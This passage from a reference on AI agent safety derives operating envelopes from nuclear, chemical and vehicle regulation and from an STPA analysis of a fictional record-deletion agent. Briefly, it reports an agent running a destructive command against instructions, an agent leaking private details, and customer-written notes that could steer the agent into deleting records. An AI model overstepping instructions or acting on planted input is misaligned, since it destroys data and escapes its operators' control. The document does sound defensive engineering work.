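- adequate procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place;
- a new plant has had its hazard analysis, and somebody has dealt with the recommendations;
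- a modified plant has been through the procedure for managing changes;
- everyone who will operate the process has completed their training.

Most of this is about whether the plant was built to the design that was analysed. If that design included a relief valve and the contractor left it out, the analysis doesn't show that the plant is safe.

*Management of change* keeps the safety analysis and the operating limits consistent. The employer needs a written procedure for any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, except a "replacement in kind", which is a new part that meets the same design specification. The employer must first consider the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, what has to change in the operating procedures, and who must authorise it. The employer must also tell staff about the change before restarting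 the process. Such a procedure is meant to make employers review decisions like switching off the refrigeration at Bhopal. It is less clear whether a new version of an AI model could ever count as a replacement in kind, and the answer affects who should reopen an agent's limits.

### Automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles cannot list every situation a car might meet, so they restrict the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as the type of road, the weather or the time of day. The term for these restrictions, *operational design domain*, comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International.

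An operational design domain matters most when no human is watching the system. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a driver-assistance regulation published in the Official Journal of the European Union, distinguishes automated driving from driver assistance on this basis. An automated driving system must handle every situation reasonably to be expected within its operational design domain without further input from the driver, whereas an assistance system has "system boundaries" and the driver stays responsible for handling whatever it misses. Leaving an AI agent unsupervised overnight is closer to automated driving, so the operator needs to set conditions that hold without a person's attention.

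The most detailed precedent is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer a car within its lane and control its speed for extended periods without driver input. The UN treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

By default the system is off each time the driver starts the engine. It may become active only after a deliberate action by the driver, and only if all of these conditions hold:

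- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened;
- the driver is available to take over, judging by signs such as blinking or head movement in the last 30 seconds;
- no failure affects the system's safety or function;
- the recorder that stores who was in control is working;
- the environment and the road allow operation;
- the system's self-check has given a positive result;
- the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates oncoming traffic.

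Only some of these conditions concern the automated system. The others concern the driver, the road, the weather and the recorder, so they can be violated even when the lane-keeping computer works perfectly, for example if the driver is in the back seat.

The system must continuously check itself for failures and confirm its sensors' detection range. As an example, the regulation says the system can confirm the range by having detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started. This is a stronger check than relying on the sensor's own fault reports, because a sensor covered in mud might report no fault. If the system can no longer meet the regulation's requirements, it must be impossible to activate, so a warning light alone is not enough.

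The manufacturer must also declare a maximum speed based on how far ahead the system can detect things, and a definition in the regulation allows for sensors deteriorating over the vehicle's lifetime. The original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), required a forward range of at least 46 metres and capped the speed at 60 km/h. A testing body had to verify that the car detected a road user at the declared distance or further.

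Some arithmetic shows why the two figures belong together, although this is only a plausibility check and not the regulators' own derivation. The system has to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. At 60 km/h the car covers 16.67 metres a second. Braking at 5 m/s², above which the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre, it needs

16.67² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 27.8 metres

to stop. With a range of 46 metres, about 18 metres remain, which gives the system 1.1 seconds to recognise the obstacle and begin braking. At 130 km/h the same braking would take about 130 metres, so a sensor that is adequate at 60 would be useless for the purpose.

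GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the cap to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes. These go together as well. A manufacturer may declare a speed above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder, presumably because a car standing in a fast lane is a danger to everyone behind it. A higher limit is available to a system with a better safe state. (A *safe state* is a condition in which people can put a system and leave it without causing a loss.)

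The car must also keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed. At 60 km/h the gap for a passenger car is 1.6 seconds, so the minimum is

16.67 m/s × 1.6 s ≈ 26.7 metres.

At 30 km/h the minimum gap falls to 1.3 seconds, or 10.8 metres. Heavy vehicles and buses need 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h, or 40 metres. If another car cuts in, it will put the system in breach of this limit. The system must then restore the distance at the next opportunity, but without braking hard unless there is a risk of collision. The regulators evidently judged a brief breach less dangerous than hard braking in traffic.

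If one of the activation conditions stops holding during the drive, the system generally has to ask the driver to take over at once. The request must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, after at least ten seconds the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. For a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre immediately. Afterwards the system switches off, and the driver can reactivate it only after starting the engine again.

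### What the three have in common

| | Nuclear power | Chemical processing | Automated lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where limits come from | Accident analyses in the safety report | Evaluation of what each deviation would cause, then a hazard analysis | Sensor range and specified traffic situations |
| Limits on safeguards | Limiting conditions for equipment such as emergency cooling | Employer must correct faulty alarms, interlocks and relief valves, or keep the process safe by other means meanwhile | Working recorder, passed self-check, available driver |
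| Response to a breach | Shut down, or take a permitted remedial action | Follow written steps; shut down in specified emergencies | Ask the driver to take over, then stop the car |
| Who may restart | NRC after a breached safety limit; otherwise the company | The employer, following a start-up procedure | The driver, after restarting the engine |

Companies deploying agents are most likely to overlook the row on safeguards. Under all three sets of rules, a broken safeguard is a reason to stop or to act, even if the main process is running normally. At PocketOS, nobody had made the agent's permission to run depend on having a backup stored separately from the live data.

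Stopping is the usual response to a breach, but not the only one. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a shutdown or other corrective action after a breach of a safety limit, unless shutting down would further reduce the margin of safety. Someone therefore has to work out the right response to each breach in advance, because an operator facing an alarm is in a poor position to do it.

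Who can authorize a restart depends on what the breach implies. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the protection meant to prevent this did not work. That puts the analysis in doubt, so an outside body has to agree before the plant runs again. A failed pump that is still within its repair time doesn't raise that doubt, and the company can deal with it. The automated car has the weakest arrangement of the three, since a driver who has just ignored several warnings is allowed to restart the car and carry on.

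### Where the comparison with agents weakens

Reactor engineers can calculate how pressure changes when a valve closes, because they know the physics. No comparable equation gives the chance that an agent deletes the wrong records as its task gets longer or somebody connects another tool. This weakens any limit on the agent's own behavior, but affects limits on its surroundings much less. For example, if a company makes a restorable backup of its records every 24 hours and keeps it out of the agent's reach, a mistaken deletion can destroy at most 24 hours of changes, whichever model is running.

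Automated driving is an intermediate case because physics can be used to calculate braking distances but not whether the system will recognise a pedestrian. For traffic situations it does not specify, the United Nations regulation sets the minimum performance at the level of a "competent and careful human driver". That benchmark works because people broadly agree on what careful driving looks like. It would be harder to use for an agent that both edits code and answers customers.

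The older industries also change slowly. A reactor runs for decades, and the NRC took 13 years to get from its first proposal for slimmer specifications to a final rule. An agent's model can be replaced overnight by the company that supplies it, and an employee can connect a new tool in a minute, so a review that takes months would be out of date by the time it was finished. Vehicle regulators face a milder version of this problem. Regulation 157 defines an identification number for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval, so that an inspector can tell which software the approval covers. The rules themselves still have to change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems that have approval under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

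There are few enough nuclear reactors for each to have its own licence and safety analysis. An agent may run in thousands of companies, each with different tools and backups, and nobody is going to write a full safety report for every one. There are many automated cars too, but regulators can approve a whole type at once because they restrict it to one kind of road, such as motorways. A general-purpose agent has no comparable setting to which regulators could restrict it.

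The nuclear industry partly solved a smaller version of this problem. At first each plant wrote its own specifications, and these varied so much that companies and inspectors interpreted them differently. The NRC then issued standard specifications for each reactor design, with square brackets around plant-specific values and equipment. An agent's developer could similarly supply the conditions that hold for every customer and leave blanks for details such as the age of the backup or the name of the person on call. Customers would still need a local analysis to fill in the blanks, and might skip it if they were in a hurry.

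Criterion 4 relies partly on operating experience, which builds up slowly when there are few plants and serious accidents are rare. With thousands of copies of an agent running, a missing limit would show up much sooner, provided the companies running them reported what went wrong. But if the fault is in the model the copies share, the same loss could occur with many of them before the first report arrives.

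## How does a hazard analysis produce limits for an agent, step by step?

The company with the deletion agent is a worked example, and both the company and its figures are invented. Its agent looks for duplicate customer records in the live database, merges them and deletes the leftovers. It also emails customers, for instance to ask which of two addresses is current. A policy checker between the agent and its tools allows or blocks each command. Another program backs up the database every night at 2 a.m., and one employee is on call.

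An analyst can derive a set of limits from this description in five steps. The first four are ordinary STPA, as Leveson and Thomas describe it. The fifth uses tables of contexts, a published extension of STPA, to decide when the company should permit each action. The formal definition of the envelope, given after these steps, is this reference's own.

### Losses and hazards

The company's managers, customer service staff and lawyer settle on three losses:

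- L-1: The company permanently loses customer records.
- L-2: A customer's private details reach someone else.
- L-3: A customer goes without service for more than one working day.

They include L-3 because a recovery can succeed and still take too long, as the car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS found out. The analyst then writes down the hazards and the losses that each can lead to:

- H-1: The system can delete records that nobody could restore (L-1, L-3).
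- H-2: More records are wrong or missing than staff can repair in one working day (L-3).
- H-3: An outgoing email contains private details about someone other than its recipient (L-2).
- H-4: A customer has no live record and nobody has noticed (L-1, L-3).

H-4 can lead to permanent loss because the company discards its backups after 30 days. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing about seven to ten hazards at this stage and adding detail later. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means.

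### Commands and feedback

Next, the analyst maps who gives commands to whom. A manager gives the agent its task and instructions. The agent sends commands to merge, delete and email, and the checker allows or blocks them. The database and the mail server carry out the allowed commands and report the results to the agent. The person on call can stop the agent and restore records. The backup program makes new copies and discards old ones.

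Leveson and Thomas warn that a command on this map may not be obeyed. The manager may have told the agent never to delete a record it is unsure about, but the PocketOS agent ran a destructive command despite instructions not to.

Every controller acts on a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. The analyst identifies the feedback a controller needs by asking what information its job requires. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must be able to detect skids, which it can do from wheel speeds.

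The same reasoning exposes a gap in the company's design. The checker should allow a deletion only if somebody could reverse it, which depends on how old the latest backup is and whether it can be restored. But the checker receives neither piece of information, because the backup program reports only to the person on call, in a nightly message that the backup has "completed". Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the map can reveal flaws like this.

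### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each command and looks for contexts in which it leads to a hazard. The agent's delete command gives an example of all four forms:

| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent deletes a record when nobody could restore it | H-1 |
| Withheld | The agent does not delete a duplicate whose email address now belongs to someone else | H-3 |
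| Mistimed | The agent deletes duplicates before copying their order histories to the surviving records | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a bulk deletion running past the number of records that staff can restore in a day | H-2 |

The last form applies only to commands that continue over time, such as a bulk deletion that may run for hours. It doesn't apply to deleting a single record, which finishes immediately.

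The agent's other commands need the same analysis. The agent might email one customer's private details to another (H-3). Two instances of the agent might work on the same records, so that one deletes a record while the other deletes its duplicate (H-4). People and other programs can give unsafe commands too. For example, the person on call might stop the agent halfway through a batch of merges and leave hundreds of records incomplete.

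Leveson and Thomas require each entry to name the controller, the form, the command, the context and the hazard. The context must be the true state of the system. It would be a mistake to write "The agent deletes a record when it wrongly believes a backup exists", because the false belief is only one possible cause, and writing it here could lead an analyst to overlook the others.

The analyst keeps an unsafe action on the list even if the checker would block the command. Leveson and Thomas require this because STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the safeguard doesn't work as intended or doesn't suit the situation. After listing the unsafe actions, the analyst judges whether the safeguards against them are adequate.

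They also claim that every unsafe command provably takes one of the four forms. That seems right, but an analyst can go through all four for every command and still fail to think of a context that makes a command unsafe.

### Loss scenarios

Loss scenarios explain how unsafe commands come about, or how sound ones go wrong.

In one scenario, the agent deletes records that nobody can restore because a backup failed unnoticed. The backup program runs out of disk space one night and writes an incomplete file, but it still reports that it has completed because it reached the end of its instructions. The person on call reads the message and leaves the agent running, without any feedback about whether the copy is usable. The eventual limit therefore requires a backup that someone has tested by restoring it.

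In another scenario, two customers are both called Ana Costa. The agent mistakes them for one person and merges their records, leaving one record with the first customer's invoices and the second customer's email address. A week later, the agent emails an invoice to that address. The checker allows the email because the recipient matches the record. The second Ana Costa receives the first one's invoice, even though the checker worked as its designers specified. To prevent this, the checker would have to look up the address in a source that the agent cannot change.

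Two instances of the agent can do damage even if both correctly identify which records belong to the same customer. Both find the same pair of duplicates. The first instance decides to keep record A and delete record B, while the second decides to keep B and delete A. Each deletion is reasonable on its own and looks reasonable to someone reading the log, but together they remove the customer from the database.

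In the other type of scenario, the command is correct but does not take effect. The person on call notices a problem and stops the agent, but the database has already accepted 200 deletions and still carries them out. A count of completed deletions would leave out those 200, so the checker should count each deletion when it allows it.

For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could cause the same flaw. A customer could write in the notes on their own account that somebody else's account is a duplicate and should be removed. The agent reads the notes as part of its work, so outsiders can influence its beliefs about the records.

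Analysts mostly rely on their own reasoning to find these scenarios. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) quotes a complaint that this step "feels ad-hoc" compared with identifying unsafe control actions, and proposes a more formal way to build scenarios and check for gaps. Without such a method, the limits may depend partly on who does the analysis.

### From contexts to limits

An analyst using standard STPA next negates each unsafe control action to get a constraint, as with the hazards. But a company that wants to know when it may run the agent also needs to know how these constraints combine.

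*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives a procedure for this. The analyst picks a command, lists the variables that affect whether it is dangerous, writes out every combination of their values, and marks the combinations in which the command leads to a hazard. The analyst then does the same for withholding the command.

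Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, analyzes the command to open a train's doors. He considers five variables: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency, whether someone is in the doorway, and how far open the doors are. These variables have 324 possible combinations if each can also be "unknown". His table for giving the command needs only five rows, because many of the differences do not affect whether giving it is hazardous. For example, opening the doors while the train is moving is hazardous wherever the train is.

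That includes emergencies, when passengers might want to get out. Thomas notes that this is a design decision, under which staff should move passengers to other cars, stop the train, and then open the doors. So a context table can contain choices as well as facts, and somebody should record who made each choice.

For the agent's delete command, three variables come out of the earlier steps. Each can be true, false or unknown, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. They reduce to four rows:

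| Restore-tested backup under 24 hours old? | At most 1,000 deletions since that backup, counting this one? | Only instance working on these records? | Does deleting lead to a hazard? | Permit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No or unknown | Any | Any | H-1 | No |
| Yes | No or unknown | Any | H-2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No or unknown | H-4 | No |

The company permits deletion in one of the 27 combinations. It chose to treat "unknown" like "no", so a broken monitor stops the work even if the backup is fine. Otherwise, the agent could delete records while nobody knows whether they could be restored.

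Even in the permitted row, the agent may delete the wrong record. The table shows only that the company could restore it before anyone suffered a loss.

The two figures come from what the company's staff can do. A backup does not contain anything that changed after the program made it. Staff say they can reconstruct up to a day's changes from order emails and payment receipts, but no more, so the backup must be less than 24 hours old. As for the number of deletions, restoring the whole database would wipe out every order taken since the backup, so staff would have to put records back individually. They can restore 125 an hour, and a working day has eight hours:

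125 × 8 = 1,000 records.

The second figure also depends on somebody reviewing the log of deletions before each backup. If nobody does, the count would still reset each night, and wrong deletions could pile up over several nights until there are far more than 1,000 to repair. The analyst should write this assumption next to the limit.

A similar table for email has three variables: whether the recipient is outside the company, whether the message contains private fields such as a birth date, and whether those fields concern the recipient. If the company allows its own staff to see the data, the only combination that leads to H-3 is an email to an outside recipient that contains private fields about someone else.

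The analyst can now trace each limit back to a loss:

| Loss | Hazard | Unsafe control action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1, L-3 | H-1 | The agent deletes a record when nobody could restore it | Deletion only with a restore-tested backup less than 24 hours old |
| L-3 | H-2 | The agent continues a bulk deletion beyond what staff can repair in a day | At most 1,000 deletions between backups, across all instances |
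| L-2 | H-3 | The agent emails private details to someone they do not concern | No outside email carrying private fields, except to the person they concern |
| L-1, L-3 | H-4 | The agent deletes a record while another instance deletes its duplicate | One active instance per data partition |

(A data partition is a separate portion of the database, such as the customers in one region.)

These limits depend on the system around the model, not on the model itself. The age of the backup depends on the backup program and on whoever tests its copies. The limit of 1,000 depends on how fast staff can repair records. Whether an email is acceptable depends on how its contents relate to its recipient, and the number of instances depends on how the company schedules them. All four limits would still apply if the company switched to a model that scored twice as high on every benchmark.

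The trace table also helps when somebody wants to change a limit. If the company hires two more people who can restore records, it can see from the table that the 1,000 may rise but the 24 hours should not change.

Sometimes both acting and not acting lead to a hazard. Thomas gives the example of a valve on a nuclear plant's main steam line. If a pipe ruptures, leaving the valve open can overcool the plant or, depending on the pipe, spread contaminated water. But if the other cooling systems aren't working properly, closing the valve cuts off the only cooling there is. This conflict occurs in 7 of the table's 16 combinations. Thomas suggests it may be best to keep the valve open for limited cooling until the operators find a solution.

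The deletion agent can face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it has merged two records but not yet deleted the duplicate, which has an outdated email address, when the backup becomes more than 24 hours old. Deleting the duplicate leads to H-1. If the agent leaves it, it may later email private details to whoever has that address now, which is H-3. The company can avoid both hazards by keeping the duplicate and blocking all emails to that customer until there is a new backup. An analyst who considered deletion and email separately would probably have missed this problem.

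Tables like these grow quickly. Ten variables with three values each would give 59,049 combinations. Thomas shows that software could use three rules to fill in the steam valve's table for not closing the valve. But software can't detect a missing variable. If nobody had thought about two instances running at once, the agent's table would have had 9 combinations and looked just as complete.

### The envelope in symbols

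The context table covers one command at a time, but an agent can issue hundreds before anybody reacts, so the operating envelope has to account for more than the next command. The envelope is the set of system states from which, under the stated assumptions about the surroundings, nothing the agent can do leads to a hazard before safeguards restore a safe state.

In symbols, let *s* be a state of the whole agent system. Let *A(s)* be all the sequences of actions that the agent can carry out starting from *s*, and let *W* be all the ways in which the surroundings may behave under the stated assumptions. For a particular sequence *a* and behaviour *w*, let *T*-hazard be the time until the system reaches a hazard, which is infinite if it never does, and let *T*-safe be the time until the safeguards put the system in a safe state. Then the envelope *E* is

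*E* = { *s* : for every *a* in *A(s)* and every *w* in *W*, either *T*-hazard = ∞ or *T*-safe < *T*-hazard }.

Suppose the agent deletes 20 records a minute, and the only safeguard is the person on call, who stops it within 15 minutes of an alarm. In that time the agent can delete another

20 × 15 = 300 records.

The alarm therefore has to go off by the 700th deletion. If the count reaches 800 without an alarm, the system is still within the limit of 1,000 but already outside the envelope, because the agent could reach 1,100 before anyone stopped it. The limit is the same for any model, but the safeguards have to act earlier if the model is faster. With a model that works twice as fast, the alarm would have to go off by the 400th deletion.

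A faster safeguard enlarges the envelope. If the database itself refuses the 1,001st deletion and the agent cannot change that setting, the sequence that breaks the limit is no longer in *A(s)*, and the agent can safely use the whole allowance. A policy checker that misses 3% of bad commands does not enlarge the envelope, because the agent could still get a bad command through. The company would need to strengthen the block or make the action reversible. Otherwise, it would have to state openly that it accepts some chance of a hazard, which this strict definition does not allow for.

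The definition is closely related to *invariant sets* in control theory. Roughly, a set of states is invariant if a system that starts in it can be kept in it, whatever disturbances occur within some assumed range. For example, a car with brakes no stronger than those in the lane-keeping example needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If it is travelling at that speed 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver can stop it in time. The states that leave enough room to stop, each a pair of speed and distance, form an invariant set.

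This approach differs from control engineering in two ways. Control engineers usually expect the machine's controller to keep the system safe, whereas here the safeguards do that, and the agent counts as one of the disturbances because nobody can be sure what it will do. Also, a system can stay in an invariant set indefinitely, whereas the envelope only requires the safeguards to bring the system to a safe state in time. Somebody then decides whether to restart the agent.

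The engineer also has equations for the car, whereas the company has a count, a few time measurements and some assumptions about its staff. The company can use these to set limits for the backup and the number of deletions, but it has no comparable way to calculate a limit for the contents of an email.

### "Can take" or "is expected to take"

A great deal depends on the word "can" in the definition. Suppose tests show that the agent deletes the wrong record once in every 200 deletions. The company can repair 1,000 records a day, so if it relied on the expected number of mistakes, it could allow

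1,000 × 200 = 200,000 deletions

between backups. By asking what the agent can do, the company assumes that every deletion might be wrong and allows only 1,000. If the database has 50,000 duplicates, the cautious limit stretches the work over 50 days. At 20 deletions a minute, the agent could otherwise finish in about 42 hours.

That is a major drawback, and the company trusts its human employees based on what it expects them to do, even though an administrator could also delete the whole database. The cautious reading can also be absurdly strict. An agent with unrestricted access to a computer can do almost anything on it, so its envelope would be empty and the company could never switch it on.

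However, the one-in-200 figure holds only for conditions like those of the test, and software mistakes tend to cluster. If the agent starts treating everybody at the same address as one person, it may get hundreds of deletions wrong in a row. PocketOS could reasonably have expected its agent to follow the rule against destructive commands, but what the agent could do depended on the token it found.

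If an agent's envelope is empty because the agent can do too much, the company can enlarge the envelope by taking away some of the agent's access, so the absurd case is a weaker objection than it seems. For example, the company can give the deletion agent a credential that works only on one partition and cannot touch the backups. Under the "expected" reading, the company would have little reason to do this as long as the agent behaved well in tests.

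A sensible compromise is to base the limit on what the agent can do when the loss is irreversible, as with L-1. For losses the company can put right at a tolerable cost, it could rely on expected behaviour with a generous margin and record that as an assumption. The backup limit would then stay strict, while managers could reasonably argue about the 1,000.

The email limit, read strictly, is hard to meet. A checker can look for birth dates, but it may miss a date written out in words or a mention that a customer has just turned 40. The calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment raises the same problem. One solution is to let the agent choose only from prepared messages, while a separate program fills in the details from the recipient's own record. The agent then can't put private details into an email, but it also can't answer an unusual question.

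### Published procedures that go part of the way

Automated parking offers a precedent for using a hazard analysis to choose permitted operating conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study a car that drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space. The car relies on a neural network to detect obstacles and must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

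They begin with a graph of the car's abilities and the surroundings each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the sun's angle and the lighting. Then they take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and trace the events that lead to it and follow from it. They use a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an event down into combinations of causes, to reach the most basic events. For each event, they note the conditions that affect it. Rain, fog and speed affect detection, while a wet or snow-covered surface affects braking. These conditions become the attributes of the car's operational design domain, much as the age of the backup became a variable in the context table.

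The numerical limits come from outside the hazard analysis. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance take their bands from an industry guide, which defines heavy rain as starting at 0.77 cm an hour and the densest fog as visibility below 60 metres. They then refine the boundaries by running simulations and using *decision trees*, which learn if-then rules from data, to separate the conditions inside the domain from those outside it.

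The example rules they print show why somebody needs to check learned limits. One rule puts a car going faster than 43.79 km/h in certain light outside the domain. Another puts a car going faster than 56.64 km/h in the same light inside it, provided there is little rain. A car doing 60 km/h in that light on a dry day is therefore both inside and outside the domain. If the fog variable means visibility, as it does in their list of attributes, two further rules admit a fast car in heavier rain when visibility is at most about 2.6 km and exclude it when visibility is better. These results may be printing errors or accidents of the simulation data. Either way, nobody could explain them by a cause of collisions, whereas the company can explain its limit of 1,000.

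While the car is driving, a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on each other) uses the current conditions to calculate how much confidence to place in the detector. The implementation is a proof of concept. Because the approach starts from one component, the detector, it is less suited to finding problems in how working parts interact, as when the two instances delete each other's surviving record.

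Two earlier studies apply STPA to AI and so start from the whole system, but they stop before setting operating limits. In 2024, Rismani and colleagues analysed a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams, covering data collection and model development as well as use, and turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. The main steps of STPA needed few changes, which is evidence that the method can be applied to AI. However, the lead author did the analyses, and only four people tried an early draft of the guideline.

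Their sepsis case is useful for mapping an agent system because it shows that who controls whom can depend on workplace rules. Physicians control the warning software if they may ignore it, but the software in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on every warning. Similarly, the agent at the database company could in effect control the on-call person who formally supervises it, if that person has orders to approve whatever it proposes. Rismani and colleagues also count coordination failures, such as a team receiving the wrong safety requirements, as unsafe control actions. At the database company, the storage team might cut backup retention from 30 days to 7 without telling anyone.

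*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) describes work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages. The aim was to prevent planning decisions based on wrong information. The analysis identified 17 unsafe control actions, such as a search component returning irrelevant records or a person failing to oversee the answers. Schulker then compared these actions with the kinds of metrics available for language models and found that some kinds were irrelevant to the losses. He found nothing in the literature to help measure cyber and information security problems, such as unauthorised access, though that was in January 2024 and the gap has probably narrowed.

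This is a good way to decide which component ratings to collect. The database company would want to know how often its checker misses a private field in an email, but it wouldn't need the agent's score on a coding benchmark.

PHASE ends in safety requirements, and Schulker's analysis leads to constraints such as data curation and automated testing. Some requirements are finished once a developer builds them in, such as making the checker look up addresses where the agent can't change them. Others can stop being met on any night after the system goes live. To set operating conditions, a company has to pick out the requirements that can lapse, because somebody has to keep checking those.

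## What must the operating envelope specify?

A company should write down its operating envelope in enough detail that somebody who took no part in the hazard analysis can tell whether the agent may run tonight. For the deletion agent, the document mainly lists limits on backups, deletions, emails and instances. The analyst worked out those limits for one task, one set of people and one set of credentials, so the document must also record all three.

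There is no agreed list of what an AI agent's operating envelope must specify. The ten items below combine what nuclear licences and vehicle regulations specify with what the analysis of the deletion agent relied on. The entries, like the company, are fictional.

| What to specify | Why | Entry for the deletion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task and domain | The analysis covered this work and no other | Merge and delete duplicate customer records, and email customers about them |
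| People and roles | Stopping the agent and repairing its mistakes take particular people | One person on call who can stop the agent within 15 minutes; staff who can restore 125 records an hour the next working day |
| Permitted actions, with bounds on their parameters | A command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its arguments | Delete one named record per command, after copying its order history; no deletion by search term |
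| Data sources and permitted flows | Two acceptable tools can leak data between them | Private fields go only to the person they concern; a customer's notes are never grounds for deleting a record |
| Network and credentials | The agent can do whatever its access allows | A credential for one partition and none for the backups; connections only to the database and mail server, through the checker |
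| Number of agents, run length, rate and spending | Small effects add up, and people need time to react | One instance per partition; runs of at most two hours; in total, 20 deletions a minute and 1,000 between backups; $40 of model use per run |
| Minimum condition of safeguards | The agent can behave normally while a safeguard is broken | A restore-tested backup less than 24 hours old; a working checker; an answer from the person on call to a test alert |
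| Response to a breach | Nobody should have to invent one during an alarm | Alert the person on call at 700 deletions; refuse any after 1,000; block emails to customers who still have a duplicate |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Test results apply to the versions that people tested | The versions named in the test record; no run with any other |
| Assumptions and supporting evidence | Somebody has to notice when an assumption stops being true | Staff can restore 125 records an hour (timed drill); somebody reviews the deletion log before each backup (signed log) |

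The bounds on each action's parameters matter as much as the list of permitted actions. Without those bounds, permission to "delete records" would cover both removing one duplicate and emptying the database with a single command. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets similar bounds on payments by a fictional banking assistant. The customer approves one exact payment, including its payee, amount, currency and date, and the assistant needs a new approval if any of these changes.

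An agent can leave its envelope while still working well. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is forbidden to do so at certain hours by the hospital's rules. According to the paper, leaving the permitted conditions cancels every guarantee that depends on them, so the robot should enter a minimal-risk state even if it is driving well. The same reasoning applies if somebody switches the deletion agent to an untested model. The agent might make no mistakes that night, but the company would have no evidence for expecting that.

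### Limits that depend on one another

A flat list gives each quantity its own limit, which works only if the quantities don't affect one another. The deletion agent's alarm level of 700, for instance, holds only for 20 deletions a minute and a 15-minute response. For *r* deletions a minute and a response of *t* minutes, the alarm must go off by deletion number

1,000 − (*r* × *t*).

| Deletions a minute | Stopped within 5 minutes | Stopped within 15 minutes | Stopped within 30 minutes |
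|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 850 | 700 |
| 20 | 900 | 700 | 400 |
| 40 | 800 | 400 | No safe value |

A rate of 40 deletions per minute is workable with a 15-minute response, as is a rate of 20 with a 30-minute response. But a rate of 40 with a 30-minute response allows 1,200 deletions after the alarm, so even an alarm on the first deletion would be too late. A list of separate limits that capped the rate at 40 and the response time at 30 minutes would permit this combination.

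The company could write the formula into the envelope and have software evaluate it every night, or it could fix one combination, such as 20 deletions a minute and a 15-minute response time. A fixed combination is easier to check, but it wastes some of the allowance on nights when the person on call can respond in five minutes.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) rates agents on two five-level scales: autonomy, which is how much an agent does without people, and agency, which is what it can see and affect. The more autonomously an agent works, the fewer of its mistakes people correct, and the narrower the range of actions its operator can reliably allow. For example, an agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page could run unattended, whereas one that updates official records might act only when a person triggers each step. The paper describes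 this relationship qualitatively and gives no formula.

They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. They are right that approval doesn't affect reversibility, since a manager's signature doesn't make a deletion easier to undo. But whether the company can undo a deletion also depends on its backup, so a tool's "reversible" label can stop being true. It is safer to write into the envelope the condition that makes the action reversible.

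### Limits on cumulative effects

An agent can stay within a per-action limit and still do unacceptable damage in total. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents and a price alert that made buying look sensible to all of them at once. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company tolerated $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, where exposure is the money it would not get back after cancellations and other remedies.

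With only the individual limits in place, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times that tolerance. The individual limits were enough for ten agents, but with a thousand agents the exposure reached 48 times the tolerance.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared budget. Before each order goes through, trusted software outside the agents charges 52% of the order's value to a common account, and refuses the order if the charge would push the account above $250,000. A $50,000 order uses $26,000, so nine such orders fit and a tenth doesn't. The rate is deliberately high, because the simulated orders lost about 25% of their value on average and only one in twenty lost more than 52%. None of the 300 runs went over the tolerance. However, the budget let through only 14% of the burst of orders that followed the alert.

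The researchers also tried a circuit breaker that halted all the agents once the observed loss reached the limit. When losses took 50 time steps to become visible, exposure still reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the orders had already gone through. The multiples depend on parameters the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence about real companies. But the arithmetic applies generally, since fifty orders of $50,000 come to $2.5 million.

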